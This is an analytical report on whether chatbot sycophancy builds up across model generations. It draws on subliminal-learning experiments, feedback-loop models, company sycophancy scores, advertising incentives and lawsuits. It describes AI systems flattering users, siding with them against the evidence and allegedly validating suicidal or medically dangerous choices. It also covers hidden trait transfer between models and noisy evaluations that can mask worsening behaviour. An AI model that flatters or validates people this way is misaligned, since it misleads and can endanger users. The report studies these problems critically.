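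A habit such as flattery could pass from one model to its successor in several ways, and experiments support some of them. The evidence that habits get stronger as they are passed on comes mostly from small models and from traits other than flattery. Since 2025, the flattery scores that companies publish for their own chatbots have mostly improved.

### Copying a model or its answers

Flattery passes most directly from one model to the next when a developer keeps training the existing model. The successor starts with the same weights and keeps any behaviour that the new training doesn't change. Frequent updates to a model already on sale could work this way, though it isn't publicly known whether HH inherited any of its flattery from GG.

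A company can also fine-tune a new base model on an existing model's answers, which may be flattering. Reviewers could remove any flattery they find in those answers, but some traits can pass from one model to another through text that shows no sign of them.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) described this effect and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded any list that contained anything else and fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student then often gave the teacher's animal as its favourite. In one series of tests, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9 to 50 per cent.

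Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and student came from the same or closely related models. Successive versions from one company could meet that condition, but models from two rival companies usually wouldn't. Nief and colleagues found that the effect appeared when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model's weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the student seeing the same opening instructions in the test as in training. When the test omitted those instructions, mentions of wolves fell from 50 to 13 per cent. Nief's team couldn't inspect OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where Cloud's team had found the effect reliably.

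For a company that retrains all of a model's weights, openly flattering examples are probably a greater risk than lists of numbers. Still, OLMo 3 acquired its tendency to give way from Qwen models, which belong to a different family, so Blank and colleagues' work is a reason not to dismiss hidden transfer.

### Training on what earlier models wrote

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists information that users provide or generate among the model's training data. Logged conversations contain the old model's replies as well as users' messages, so training on whole conversations may teach a new model to write like the old one. People also post chatbot answers on websites, where developers gather text for initial training.

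Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how far a bias can grow when a model's output keeps returning as training data. In each round, the dataset gains *m* new examples from people and *k* from the current model. If a model is never more than *δ* more biased than the data it learned from, then the total increase in bias, over any number of rounds, is at most:

*δ* × (*m* + *k*)/*m*

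Suppose *δ* is 2 percentage points. If half of the new examples come from the model, the bias can never rise by more than 4 points. If nine tenths come from the model, the limit is 20 points. Even a small share of fresh examples from people therefore stops the bias from growing indefinitely.

The size of *δ* depends on how the model chooses an output from the probabilities it has learned. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of health workers in which nobody could tell the doctors from the nurses, and two thirds of the labels are "nurse". A program that always gives the likeliest label will call everyone a nurse and make the next dataset more lopsided, while one that answers "nurse" two thirds of the time will leave the proportions unchanged. In their text experiments, toxicity and repetition grew over the rounds, but much less when the program sampled words according to their probabilities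 than when it searched for the likeliest text. A chat model trained on preferences is closer to the first program, because its training favours the highest-scoring answer, so *δ* could be large for flattery.

The nearest thing to an experiment on successive language models concerns gender bias. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions. The model then wrote its own biographies, which became the training data for the next round. In one version of the experiment, it continued the openings of real biographies, and in the other it wrote whole biographies after reading three real ones.

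The researchers measured how much better the model recognised the professions of one sex than the other. The table shows this gender gap, where higher means more biased, and the model's score on a general knowledge test. Each round started from the previous round's model.

| Round | Gap, continued openings | Knowledge, continued openings | Gap, whole biographies | Knowledge, whole biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
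| 0 (real biographies) | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

In both versions, the gap widened in the first round, when the knowledge score had barely moved, so a company tracking only general quality would have missed the change. With whole biographies, the gap had almost returned to its starting point by round five, but by then the model was doing no better than guessing on the four-option test. Only the other version showed the continued growth that would be expected from a feedback loop, and that growth was uneven.

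Proskurina and colleagues also found more bias when they started every round from the base model and carried over only the biographies. Starting afresh is therefore not enough to prevent bias if the old model wrote the new training data. Their setup was extreme, since a real company would mix in a lot of human text.

### Users who change with the model

Taori and Hashimoto's limit assumes that people keep supplying the same kind of examples, which might not be true if the model changes their preferences. Someone used to hearing that every question is insightful may find an ordinary answer cold and rate it lower, and the company will treat that rating as evidence of what users want.

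*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies a related process in which chatbots and their users reinforce each other's beliefs until a whole population settles on a false one. In its mathematical model, users gather their own evidence about some quantity and also consult an AI that learns from what they believe. The AI's answer partly repeats what users told it, but they treat it as independent evidence and so count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence.

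The outcome depends on the number of users (*n*), how much weight the AI gives each user's belief (*λ*₁), and how much weight each user gives the AI's (*λ*₂). The group becomes certain of a wrong answer if *n* × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ is greater than 1, and finds the right one if it is less than 1. With 100 users, for example, setting both weights to 0.09 gives 0.81 and the group finds the right answer, while setting both to 0.11 gives 1.21 and the error becomes permanent. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group gets larger, so a chatbot with millions of users is not necessarily past the threshold.

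They also looked for the effect in WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free website over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the hypothesis is right, variety should fall faster after each switch to a newer version of the model, because that version has learned from more recent human data.

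The trend turned downwards at all three switches the researchers could test, but the rest of the evidence is mixed. Over the whole year, variety on these subjects fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and aren't sure why the drops occurred.

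The study is about variety of ideas, so it can't show whether users came to expect more praise. A company could check that by asking new users and people who have used its chatbot for a year to judge the same pairs of answers to other people's questions. But people who enjoy flattery may be more likely to stay, so the company would also need to test the same people again later.

### What a second round of training does

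The earlier example of raters who slightly prefer agreement shows why these routes matter. With a fairly weak penalty, one round of preference training multiplied the odds of agreeing by 7.4, which raised the rate of agreement from 30 to 76 per cent. A second round with the same raters multiplies the odds by 7.4 again, but the resulting rate depends on where the round starts.

If the company continues training from the first model, the odds of agreement rise from 3.2 to 23.7, which means the second model agrees 96 per cent of the time. If it starts from a fresh base that agrees 30 per cent of the time, the second model ends at 76 per cent, the same as the first. If it subtracts the full reward for agreement, the rate stays at 30 per cent through both rounds.

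In an intermediate case, the company uses a fresh base but takes some of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning from the previous model. If half come from that model and the rest would teach a 30 per cent rate, the new model starts preference training at 53 per cent.

| How the company trains each new model | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues from the previous model | 76% | 96% | 99% |
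| Fresh base, half of the examples from the previous model | 76% | 89% | 92% |
| Fresh base, a tenth of the examples from the previous model | 76% | 80% | 80% |
| Fresh base, no examples from the previous model | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Reward for agreement fully offset | 30% | 30% | 30% |

When the company mixes old and new examples, the rate rises and then levels off, as Taori and Hashimoto's result suggests. If a tenth of the examples come from the previous model, almost all of the increase happens by the second round. Only a company that keeps building on the same model ends up close to complete agreement.

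Even that depends on the reference model, because the penalty measures how far a model has moved from it. Agreement reaches 96 per cent only if the company makes the first trained model the new reference. If it keeps the original as the reference, the best possible model is the same in both rounds, and agreement stays at 76 per cent however often the company repeats the training. Two rounds with a reset reference give the same result as a single round with half the penalty.

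The example also assumes that raters' tastes stay the same. If using chatbots raised their preference for agreement from 55 to 60 per cent, a fresh base model would go from 30 to 96 per cent in one round, without inheriting anything from the earlier model. If raters instead became indifferent to flattery, it would stay at 30 per cent.

Inheritance can also work in a company's favour. Suppose the company subtracts a penalty for agreement that is slightly larger than the reward for it, so that each round multiplies the odds of agreement by 0.37. A model that agreed 76 per cent of the time would fall to 54 per cent after one round and 30 per cent after two. Whether a habit builds up or wears away therefore depends on whether its net reward is positive or negative, and a company can change that between releases.

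Outsiders can look at a commercial model's results, but they rarely know enough to say which row of the table applies to it. They would need to know which model it started from, what the penalty referred to, who wrote the example answers and how much the company offset the reward for agreement.

### Scores for successive models

OpenAI published the clearest comparison when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The company collected messages that resembled real use and might provoke a flattering answer, then graded how sycophantic each model's replies were. The most recent version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early A/B tests on real conversations, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 per cent less often to paying users.

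This is strong evidence against the idea that every generation must flatter more. It doesn't show what would have happened without intervention, because OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score as one of its rewards, which resembles the bottom row of the table or something stronger. OpenAI also doesn't say how similar the training grader was to the one it used for testing. If they were much alike, GPT-5 may have learned to satisfy that grader, including any mistakes it makes. The result from real conversations eases this concern only if people or a different grader judged them.

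Anthropic has measured its Claude models more often, with several tests. In one, a newer model continues a real conversation that an older Claude model sometimes handled badly. The newer model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it hard to change course. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73 per cent and Opus 4.1 36 per cent. The test covers more than sycophancy, but it suggests that flattery can also carry over when a user continues an old conversation with a new model.

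Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a million conversations from March and April 2026. After the company removed repeat users, there were about 38,000 in which people asked for advice on what to do in their own lives. An automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 per cent when the user pushed back and 9 per cent when they didn't.

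Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship conversations based on the ways people push back. During training, Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's published principles. To test the result, Anthropic had newer models continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship advice, and less often across all kinds of advice. Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new training data contributed, because many other things changed between the two models.

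The choice of conversations may have exaggerated the improvement. If Anthropic picked some of them because Opus 4.6 had given in, that model would do worse on them than on a random sample. According to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a reposted news report, Opus 4.7 scored about the same as earlier Claude models on the company's broader audit for bad behaviour, and expert testers still noticed "sycophantic agreement under pushback". Both findings could be right if the new training helped most in the situations it covered.

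The main comparisons are below. Each row uses a different test, so the rows can't be joined into a single trend.

| Models compared | Measured by | What was tested | Result for the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | OpenAI | Messages likely to provoke flattery | Score fell from 0.145 to 0.052 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | OpenAI | Real conversations | 69–75% less common |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Anthropic | Relationship advice, continuing a sycophantic conversation | Rate halved |
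| Earlier Claude models and Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | General behaviour audit | About the same |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | Alignment assessment | "Markedly improved" |

Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, adds that Anthropic claims a further reduction in Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8 on a group of tests that includes user wellbeing, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, describes that model as broadly comparable to Opus 5. Wellbeing tests cover much more than flattery, so similar results don't establish that sycophancy stayed level.

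A run of reported improvements can also be misleading. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses systems that choose each new version by a noisy test score. If every candidate is slightly worse than the current version, some will still score better by luck. Accepting those lowers quality on average, even though every accepted change showed a measured gain. Testing more candidates makes this more likely, and using a larger test makes it less likely.

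The same could happen with sycophancy. Suppose every candidate is actually 1 point more sycophantic than the current model on a 100-point scale, but measurement error makes the best-looking one seem less sycophantic in 40 per cent of rounds. A company that released a candidate only in those rounds would raise sycophancy by an average of 0.4 points per round while reporting every release as an improvement. Such noise is unlikely to explain a fall of almost two thirds, like the one OpenAI reported. It gives more reason to doubt a series of small gains, and a company can remove that doubt by retesting all its old models on new questions.

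### Independent tests and subtler flattery

Independent comparisons are scarcer. In Jain and colleagues' tests, GPT 5.1 was much less sycophantic about everyday quarrels than GPT 4.1 Mini. That fits OpenAI's claim of progress, but GPT 4.1 Mini is a small model, so size may explain part of the difference. Cheng and colleagues compared models, including GPT-5 according to Hindustan Times, with human advice and found that the models sided with users far more than people did. GPT-5 could still be a large improvement on GPT-4o.

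A fall in one score might also mean that the flattery has moved to areas the test doesn't measure. A journalist's small 2026 experiment for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* suggests this. She tried five ways of getting ChatGPT to flatter or agree with her. It wouldn't agree that people use only 10 per cent of their brains, even after she said she had researched the subject. It advised her not to quit a secure job to build an app without funding or technical skills. But when she asked it to guess her intelligence from a short conversation, it put her "clearly above average" and argued for this in detail, with caveats only at the end.

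Five conversations by one person are weak evidence, and nobody gave GPT-4o the same prompts for comparison. Newer models also don't all fail in this way. Anthropic says that when a user asked for an estimate of their intelligence based on their writing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flattered them excessively, while the newer Mythos Preview said it didn't have enough information to judge.

Most sycophancy tests don't measure some of the features that draw people in. Psychiatric researchers quoted in the Wall Street Journal article are also concerned about chatbots that copy a user's way of speaking and build replies on what the user has said before. A model could agree less often and still make someone feel uniquely understood. Users could also get more flattery without any model becoming more sycophantic. In GPT-5, a program called a router selects which model answers each message, and OpenAI trains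 the router continuously on signals that include which responses users prefer. If users prefer the more flattering model's answers, the router could send more messages to that model.

Overcorrection is possible too. When Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, it added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, which dampen a user's enthusiasm. A model that finds fault with every plan would do well on a test that penalises only agreement. A good test should include sound plans as well as foolish ones, and penalise the model for discouraging the sound ones.

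On balance, sycophancy as companies measure it seems to have fallen since GPT-4o, which doesn't fit the claim that each model is worse than the last. But both companies trained against it after a public scandal, so their scores are weak evidence of what happens to a model when its maker isn't trying to correct the problem, or of how long a correction lasts once the maker stops focusing on it.

### Following the loop through real products

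No public study appears to have followed successive commercial models through the whole loop, in which developers train a model on users' reactions and then collect reactions to the new model. Researchers have studied single steps or repeated the cycle with simulated users and small models.

Testing released models alone wouldn't show where the flattery came from. In the example, a model that agrees 76 per cent of the time could have inherited the habit from its predecessor with no new reward for agreement, or it could have started from a fresh base model and learned the habit again from raters. Its answers would be the same either way, but in the first case the company would need to change the starting model or its training examples, and in the second it would need to change the reward.

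A company could separate the two by training four versions of its next model that differ only in their starting point and in whether users' reactions count as a reward. The example's figures would give the following results.

| Starting point | Without users' reactions | With users' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh base, no examples from the previous model | 30% | 76% |
| Previous model | 76% | 96% |

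To see whether flattery builds up, the company would have to repeat this over at least three generations, collecting reactions to each version from a separate, randomly chosen group of users. Some users should stay with the original model throughout. If their preference for agreement didn't change while it rose in the other groups, the newer models would be the likely cause.

A study of this would also need a measure that stays constant as the models change. Anthropic uses Claude to grade Claude, and a grader with the same habits as the models it grades may come to treat flattering answers as normal. A fixed set of conversations graded by people would guard against that, along with a second set kept out of training. Every old model would have to remain available so that researchers could test all the generations on the same day with the same questions.

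Outsiders could do the last part now if companies kept retired models available to researchers. The four-way comparison needs access to training data and a lot of computing power, so only the developers could run it on their largest models. Developers of open models could try it on a smaller scale, but few of them have a chat product with enough users.

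## Whether business incentives, company policy and law correct it

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reduced flattery when they tried. Whether they keep it low depends partly on how much it harms their business. Public ridicule, lost trust and lawsuits all discourage flattery, and business customers who pay for accurate work have reason to avoid it. Published rules and sycophancy tests give staff grounds to object before a launch. But growth targets, competition, advertising and users' attachment to an agreeable model all give a company reasons to let flattery back in. OpenAI faced most of these pressures with ChatGPT in the eighteen months after it withdrew HH.

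### From GPT-5 to the end of GPT-4o

Ridicule seems to work on flattery that looks absurd in a screenshot, but not on a model that sides with the user in less obvious ways. It led OpenAI to withdraw HH within days because the fault was obvious and funny to share. It had much less effect on GG, the version OpenAI brought back. Altman had called GG sycophantic too, but no outcry forced OpenAI to withdraw it, and GPT-4o remained the default model until August 2025.

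Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its replacement, GPT-5, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models that October. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on loneliness also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises, but still did poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. These results suggest the change was more than marketing, although neither group measured everyday flattery.

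OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers after many users found GPT-5 cold and their protests pushed it to do so. This happened within 24 hours according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, or within days according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o."

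Users also protested for reasons other than flattery. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'* lists complaints that GPT-5 was too cautious and less helpful with simple tasks, among others. OpenAI later said some subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

In October the company released an update that it said was better at identifying users in distress and calming the conversation. The same month, Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange", the middle level of an internal urgency scale running from yellow to red. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in a message to all staff he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active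 users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

If the average user opens ChatGPT on three days a week, only one extra day about every seven weeks would produce a rise of that size. The memo shows that six months after HH, the head of ChatGPT saw the safer model's weak appeal as an urgent problem and set a target that HH would have helped to meet. It doesn't prove that anyone made the model more flattering, because OpenAI could have met the target with faster replies or a friendlier tone.

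A November update made the model warmer, according to Search Engine Land, and in December Altman called for better use of user signals in his "code red" memo. Users could also choose a personality and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI said in a notice of 29 January 2026 that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company changed its next models to suit users who had complained, which was another feedback loop, though one that didn't depend on thumbs-up clicks.

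Sun's experiment with compliments and changes of position showed that warmth and agreement can change separately. The November update may have made ChatGPT kinder without making it more likely to endorse a mistake. OpenAI's notice describes the newer models' personality but gives no sycophancy scores for them.

In the same notice, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. That estimate is probably too low, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries had described hundreds of millions of daily users the year before. The percentage also understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. If one user in 20 pays, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users is 2 per cent of those who could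 choose it.

The remaining users sent thousands of messages in its defence during a live podcast with Altman, and some began building their own versions through the API, which lets outside developers use OpenAI's models. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some isolated or neurodivergent people might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, and that others could grieve its loss as they would a friend's. Taking away a flattering model can therefore hurt people, even if the model was bad for many of them.

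*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that this time OpenAI removed GPT-4o on schedule, followed by GPT-5.1 on 11 March, and kept both available through the API. Users' attachment to GPT-4o had delayed its retirement by six months and influenced the models that came next, but it didn't keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT once most people had switched to other models. How far this counts as correction depends on how often the warmer successors endorse users who are wrong. If they do so as rarely as GPT-5, OpenAI has restored GPT-4o's warmth without its sycophancy.

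### What advertising changes

OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026, four days before it retired GPT-4o. The "code red" had delayed the plan so that staff could work on ChatGPT itself. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on 31 August that advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. By 21 October, ChatGPT Ads was available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

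ChatGPT shows advertisements below its answers on the free plan and on Go, which launched in the United States at $8 a month, but not on more expensive plans. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, says that a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" picks the advertisement. Such an auction usually multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. If one company bids $4 with a relevance of 0.5 and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.9, their weighted bids are 2.0 and 2.7, so the second company wins and pays about $2.22.

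Revenue depends on how many advertisements people see, even though the auction doesn't reward long conversations. Suppose advertisers pay $3 a click and one advertisement in 100 gets a click, so each one shown earns 3 cents on average. A person who sees 10 advertisements a day brings in $9 in a 30-day month, and a person who sees 20 brings in $18. Turley's argument about subscriptions doesn't cover that extra income.

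OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) includes among its principles that advertisements don't influence answers and that the company does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Its page for users, *Ads in ChatGPT*, adds that advertising runs on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers can't shape, rank or alter an answer. AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* describes a separate language model, called the orchestrator, that summarises the conversation and finds possible advertisements. It checks whether each one would be useful to the person before it considers the value to the advertiser.

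These promises are meant to stop advertisers from influencing the answers, but on neither page does OpenAI commit to how it trains the chat model or chooses between candidate models. A company could keep its advertising and chat systems entirely separate and still pick the chat model that brings people back most often, which would also show them the most advertisements. It could also compare advertising revenue per user in an A/B test of two chat models. There is no public evidence that OpenAI does this, and doing so would go against its promise to put trust before revenue. An explicit rule against using advertising data in training or launch decisions would be clearer, and an auditor could check it.

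Advertising also gives OpenAI less direct reason to flatter people about their personal troubles than about their shopping. The company doesn't allow advertisements near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. OpenAI's *Ad policies* also describe grief, loneliness and relationship distress as "personal vulnerability", which appears to be another context it keeps free of advertisements. A conversation about a quarrel with a partner, where a flattering answer can do damage, should therefore bring in no advertising revenue directly. But it may do so indirectly if the person comes back for more sympathy and later asks about something to buy, such as running shoes.

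Promises of this kind can change. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, the technology writer John Battelle (2026) notes that OpenAI reserves the right to add new formats and objectives, and he expects it to follow Google and Facebook from modest links to something far more sophisticated. He bases this on those companies' history rather than on evidence about ChatGPT. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed its advertising rules four times between March and August. The August change widened the range of companies that may advertise. OpenAI still bans advertisements near personal health conversations, so the principle most relevant to the worry about vulnerable users has held so far.

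Competitors may help to enforce company policy. During the 2026 Super Bowl, Anthropic ran commercials that made fun of advertising in AI chats. In one, a man asks his therapist how to communicate better with his mother and gets a plug for a dating site. AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* reports that Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of 225,000 in mid-February, and that its daily users increased by 11 per cent after the game. Some people may have wanted a chatbot they could trust more, but a Super Bowl commercial brings in customers whatever its message. The commercials were also about advertising rather than flattery, and nobody has shown that users leave in similar numbers when a chatbot praises them too much.

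### Whether some business models flatter less

People often argue that a chatbot's manners follow from who pays for it. The table sets out the reasoning for four kinds of business.

| Business model | Reason to flatter | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | People who would miss the praise renew. | Long conversations cost money, and people cancel a tool that misleads them. |
| Advertising | Every return visit is a chance to show more advertisements. | Advertisers may avoid a product that people distrust. |
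| Companion apps | Customers pay for the attachment itself. | A scandal or lawsuit can be very costly. |
| Sales to firms | Employees may prefer a tool that agrees with them. | Mistakes cost the firm money, and its staff can often check the work. |

Companion apps are the clearest example of companies charging for attachment. Steven Adler told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings. The episode shows what people will pay for, but not how sycophantic the chatbot was, because users can depend on a companion that doesn't flatter them.

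There is little evidence that a company's business model predicts how sycophantic its models are. When Jain and colleagues tested five models on everyday quarrels without any personal history, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sycophantic, followed by Claude Sonnet 4. Google earns most of its money from advertising, while Anthropic sells heavily to firms, so if advertising encouraged sycophancy, Claude should have been the less sycophantic of the two. One test of five models can't settle the matter, particularly since Google's advertising income came mostly from search rather than Gemini. But it does show that other differences between companies can outweigh the source of their revenue.

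The categories also overlap. OpenAI sells subscriptions, advertising, business plans and API access, and many of its customers use the same or closely related models. If the company trains one model for all of them, paying for an ad-free account won't protect anyone from behaviour the model learned from other users.

Business customers should be the strongest force for accuracy. Search Engine Land says Anthropic is gaining ground with them because of its reputation as the "safer, more predictable" supplier. But they may influence training less than their spending would imply. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude business data from training by default, so the customers with the most reason to mark down flattering answers contribute little of the feedback that models learn from. They have to express their preferences through contracts and complaints instead.

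Researchers could begin testing the effect of advertising now. People on ChatGPT's free plan can turn off advertisements if they accept lower usage limits. A team could send the same questions from accounts with advertisements, free accounts without them and paid accounts, then compare how often the answers endorse a mistake. If the team confirmed that the same model was answering, a difference would be a warning sign. But the test would find nothing if OpenAI had made a shared model more flattering to increase revenue, because all three groups would get the same flattery.

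To detect that, the team would also need to compare models released before and after February 2026 by OpenAI and by a company without advertising. If sycophancy rose by 4 points in OpenAI's models and 1 point in the other company's, the 3-point difference could come from advertising or from something else that only OpenAI changed.

### Lawsuits, inquiries and new laws

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Their complaint includes claims of wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT validated Adam's most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues, in a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, that Adam's "misuse" or "unauthorized use"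 of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is now part of a larger proceeding in San Francisco. The court coordinated twelve cases against the company in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). These steps organise the litigation but don't decide whether OpenAI is liable.

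IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes a suit over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib that alleges OpenAI's platform is designed to maximise engagement. To prove this, lawyers would want records that outsiders have never seen, including the weights of the reward signals and the results for losing candidates in A/B tests. A court can order a company to hand over relevant documents. If the cases get that far and the documents become public, they could reveal more about the feedback loop than OpenAI's own posts have, but a settlement could keep them private.

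Lawsuits are a poor remedy for ordinary flattery, though, because hardly anyone will sue over a chatbot that talked them out of apologising. Families can sue over a death, so a company worried about damages has most reason to improve how its models handle self-harm, and it could do that without stopping them from praising bad business plans.

Legal risk may also make companies less open about how their models should behave. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from medication and praised her for refusing a blood test. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers quote OpenAI's Model Spec against the company, arguing that it made its copyright rule impossible for users to override and could have done the same for advice on prescriptions.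 The allegations are unproven. If the argument succeeds, companies might write firmer rules or publish vaguer ones.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The orders cover how the companies "monetize user engagement", how they test for harm and how they use personal information from conversations. They don't restrict what the companies may train on.

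In December 2025, state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers about the problem of sycophantic and delusional outputs. They asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to testing for both before releasing a model, letting independent auditors publish their findings without prior approval, and notifying users who had received harmful outputs. The letter can't create new legal duties, so its force depends on whether the states are willing to sue under existing consumer law.

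California does have a statute. SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- maintain and publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break

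From July 2027 they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

An earlier draft of SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other techniques for increasing engagement. Legislators removed those restrictions before passing the bill. The final law addresses some consequences of engagement optimisation, such as very long sessions by children, but a company can comply with it and still train its models on every thumbs-up from users.

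China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, are less ambitious than the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published for comment in December 2025. The draft prohibited providers from making emotional dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal, and from training on users' interaction data without their separate consent. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

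The final rules may differ from that draft, but a consent requirement like this would directly affect the feedback loop. If most users refused, a company would have far less feedback to train on, and the people who agreed might be unusually fond of the product. The company could still choose between finished models by counting return visits, because that doesn't require training on anyone's conversations. To prevent both, a regulator would need rules about how companies decide which model to launch as well as rules about training data.

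### How to tell whether correction is winning

The earlier example of choosing the best-liked of five candidates gives a way to picture the balance. There, a modest link between flattery and popularity raised sycophancy by about 0.7 points per release on a 100-point scale. Suppose the company notices every *n* releases and removes a share *c* of everything that has built up. Over time, the highest level above the starting point settles at:

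0.7 × *n*/*c*

| How often the company corrects | Highest level if it removes half | Highest level if it removes nine tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Every release | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Every fourth release | 5.6 points | 3.1 points |
| Every tenth release | 14 points | 7.8 points |

Regular correction keeps flattery within limits even if the incentive never goes away. Removing half of the flattery after every release works better than removing nearly all of it after every fourth release. A company that waits for a scandal may make a large improvement each time and still have a fairly sycophantic model for most of the time between scandals. The large fall in sycophancy from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is therefore not enough to tell which row of the table describes OpenAI. Scores from the quieter releases that followed would be more informative.

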